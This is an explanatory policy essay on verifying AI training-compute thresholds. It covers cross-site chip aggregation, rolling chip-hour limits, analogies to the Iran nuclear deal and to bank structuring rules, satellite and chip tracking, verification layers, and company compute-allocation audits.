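A company with 50 H100s at each of 20 sites has no cluster near the 800-chip limit but 1,000 chips in all. A rule could add together all the hardware a company and its affiliates control, whether or not the sites are linked. Unlike the linked-site rule in the US export controls, this doesn't require a regulator to find out what the network connections are used for.

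The term should cover rented chips as well as owned ones, because otherwise a developer could avoid the rule by renting from several cloud companies. It would also need an exception for large organisations with scattered equipment. The workstations in dozens of unrelated departments at a university might together exceed 800 H100s. Letting such an organisation register once and list its sites would keep the burden small.

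Ownership rules, which add up an owner's hardware across sites, matter mainly for owners whose individual sites are small. They do little about very large runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 each. At a limit of 800 H100s, each of those data centres would have to register anyway.

A rolling 12-month limit on chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run) would correct the export rule's leniency towards long jobs. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 10^25 operations take about 7 million H100-hours. A limit of 3.5 million H100-hours in any 12 months would therefore keep a developer from reaching that total within two years.

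Under this limit, a customer could rent 3,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.2 million chip-hours, without reporting. A customer who kept 750 H100s running for three years would use about 6.6 million chip-hours a year and would have to report.

The period has to be rolling. If the count restarted every January, a developer could use 3.5 million chip-hours in November and December and another 3.5 million in January and February. The limit would also cover companies that only run models for customers, since 400 chips in constant use would exceed it, so it works better as a trigger for reporting or record-keeping than as a ban.

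### Limiting both centrifuges and uranium

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran combined a limit on equipment with a limit on accumulated material. For ten years, Iran could run up to 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant. For 15 years, it could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, enriched to at most 3.67%. Exceeding either limit was a violation. The negotiators chose the limits so that Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for one weapon.

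They needed both because stored uranium contains work that the centrifuges have already done. Iran could have reached weapons-grade uranium much faster from a large stock of partly enriched uranium than from natural uranium, even with the same number of machines. The same is true of training. If a developer starts with a model that took c operations to train, the time to reach a total of C is:

t = (C − c) / (R × u)

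With 800 H100s, an independent developer would need a year to reach 10^25 operations from scratch. Starting with a published model trained with 9 × 10^24, the same cluster would reach that total in about 37 days. The capacity limit derived above therefore works only if no such model is available. Many large models are already public, which is why Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models.

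The comparison is weaker when it comes to removing the stock. Iran gave up about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium by shipping it to Russia in 2015, but published model weights can't be collected again, because anyone may have copied them. A rule on AI training therefore has to treat them as permanently available and limit what developers add.

Iran's case also shows that measurement can detect a breach but can't enforce a limit. The United States left the agreement in 2018. When Iran exceeded the uranium limit in July 2019, inspectors confirmed it straight away, but their confirmation did not bring Iran back under the limit.

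### What banks do about split deposits

Seferis and Fist compare splitting a training run with splitting bank deposits. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. If a bank knows someone has made three deposits of $4,000 at different branches on the same day, it must treat them as one deposit of $12,000. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is a crime, even if the money was earned honestly. Banks must also report suspicious patterns involving smaller amounts.

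A compute rule could use the same three elements by adding related training jobs together, prohibiting developers from splitting them to avoid the threshold, and requiring cloud companies to report patterns that suggest splitting. The draft treaty already contains a similar ban, which forbids owners to break up a cluster to avoid declaring it or to move small groups of chips between sites to defeat monitoring.

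Compute is harder to add up than bank transactions, because banks only have to combine a day's transactions, while a cloud company would have to combine jobs over a year or two. A developer could also use several cloud companies, so somebody has to see all the records. Seferis and Fist propose that each provider verify its customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, using customer codes to keep names confidential. The central body could then look for a job at one provider that continues a job stopped at another, or for several jobs that run at the same time and exchange updates.

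Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs. Providers already record most of the data needed, such as machine counts, hours and energy use. The main missing piece is pooled reporting, which would require governments with very different laws to cooperate. The scheme also doesn't cover developers who own their machines. A cluster register would fill that gap by having owners keep the same records as cloud companies.

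### Checking capacity

Satellites become reliable for detecting data centres at 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate to about 10,000 H100s. They rely on a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In its sample, the program found every site above that size and missed every site below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container.

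Satellites can reliably reveal clusters of about 10,000 H100s or more. An unregistered cluster of 10,000 could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a year, so inspectors could use satellites to help enforce a total-compute threshold of roughly 10^26, as in California, but not the EU's 10^25. For the EU threshold, they would have to find clusters of about 800 H100s. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller clusters. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide a larger one.

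Sales records are more useful for smaller clusters. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces almost all advanced AI processors, and three firms make the fast memory they use. So a regulator could track new chips from the factory to the data centre, for small clusters as well as large ones.

Existing chips are the bigger problem, because a register that covers only new purchases would leave them out for as long as they work. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. In the unlikely case that those million chips were all in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three days.

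Future chips could help by confirming their location. A trusted computer would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Since signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Rahman rates a chip register with location checks as highly effective against companies and moderately effective against states, but many chips already in use can't be adapted for these checks.

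There is less agreement about monitoring internet traffic. *The Closing Window* mentions that internet providers could look for unusual data transfers between sites, though a competent adversary might avoid this. Rahman considers such monitoring almost useless, since most traffic is encrypted and the volumes can be ordinary. Because it would affect many innocent customers, the money is probably better spent on tracking chips.

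### Checking a total

Inspectors can detect a cluster without its owner's help, but they need inside information to find out how many operations were used to train a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to get it, called layers of verification. Each would provide largely independent evidence, so a violator would have to defeat all of them.

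| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their activity | Most detailed information | Unsolved security problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Strongest versions need new hardware |
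| Physical sensors | Meters check that the declared work accounts for all the power used | Can be added to existing chips | Needs trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Nearly ready to use | Fails if few people know or all are loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Simple and well tested | Fails if people lie well |
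| Intelligence work | Agencies collect information themselves | Needs no cooperation | Hard for other countries to confirm |

The layers that rely on people could start almost at once. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill to reward reports of illegal chip exports in a similar way. A parallel programme for training runs would be cheap and need no new hardware. It would work less well where the government itself was behind the violation, because a witness might have no safe way to come forward.

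The technical layers need more time. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but expected that violators could get around the devices until researchers had built and tested them thoroughly. That still seems to be true. In the 2026 overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty signed today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites.

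Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to runs that use thousands of chips for several months. At 40% utilisation, 3,000 H100s perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in three months, so the analysis covers a fast run near the EU threshold but not a year-long run on 800 chips. Taps and sensors could in principle work on 800-chip clusters too, but installing them at thousands of small sites would cost much more per chip.

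Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the sensor layer by clipping a measuring coil around a chip's power supply and recording 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering requests or training. A program learned to recognize permitted work (idling and answering requests) without examples of forbidden work, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 periods in which training was mixed in with permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

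Even at that low false-alarm rate, a cluster of 800 chips with one monitor per chip could produce more than 2,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could respond to fewer of them by acting only when many monitors go off together, since a large run uses many chips at once.

The reference recording is a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while the program is learning, the program may treat training as normal and never raise the alarm. Kimpson found that an incomplete recording is much easier to notice, because the program raises alarms almost constantly during permitted work. Inspectors should therefore supervise the recording and choose the software that runs during it.

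The method suits a rule under which a particular cluster may not train models at all. If a rule allows training up to a certain total, inspectors would need more than an alarm that training is taking place. They would have to add up the training hours on every chip and find out which model those hours belonged to.

### Accounting for chip-hours

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a way to do this adding up for whole companies. AI companies would regularly disclose what they use their chips for, to prove that they are devoting less compute to making models more capable.

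The company would log every job, with the chip type, the chip-hours, the person responsible and, for research, the code and data. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sort the jobs into categories. Then it would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the report. In one example, 64% of compute goes to research on capabilities and 19% to serving customers, while 7% is idle.

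Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. Executives could lie, or employees could hide projects from them. A company could also misreport without outright deception, for example by using outside compute that isn't in the log or by classifying capabilities research as something else. They recommend that companies state that they do neither, in a document that carries legal penalties for false statements. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor.

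That estimate is tentative. Larsen and Dean (2026) write in their introduction to the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog that they published it quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail. Nobody has yet tried the full system in a company with a strong reason to cheat.

Even if the estimate is right, 6% can be a lot of compute. For a company with a million H100s, 6% of all its computing equals the work of 60,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. An error of that size may be acceptable for a rule about how a company divides its compute, since moving from 64% capabilities research to 20% is a far bigger change. But it leaves room for such a company to have a secret model above the US threshold.

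The capacity limit that matches a training-compute threshold determines how accurate a company's accounts would need to be. If a regulator leaves clusters below 800 H100s unregistered because they are too slow to reach 10^25 operations within a year, it can also tolerate 800 H100s' worth of unexplained work in a registered company. The allowable error is 800 divided by the company's number of chips, so an error of 6% would be acceptable for companies with up to about 13,000 H100s. With a threshold of 10^26, the same error would be acceptable for companies with up to about 130,000. At that higher threshold, a company with a million chips would need accounts accurate to 0.8%, so the largest companies would also need taps, sensors or resident inspectors.

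For the accounts to be accurate, auditors also need to know about all the chips. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. A capacity trigger reduces this risk by producing a list of clusters, which auditors can compare with sales and power records. They can then check that logged jobs and idle time add up to the clusters' total capacity over the period. Idle time needs the same scrutiny as logged jobs, since the 7% in the example would be 70,000 chips in a company with a million.

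For a total-compute rule, the logs would also need to show which model each entry contributed to, because the law applies to individual models and Dean and Larsen's system records how much compute a company uses for each kind of work. Each research entry would already include the code, the data and links to any jobs it started, so companies could add a label for the model. An auditor could then add up all the entries for one model, including those for any synthetic data and earlier weights that the law counts. Companies would have to keep these entries for the model's whole history, because a slow run would be spread over dozens of two-week reports.
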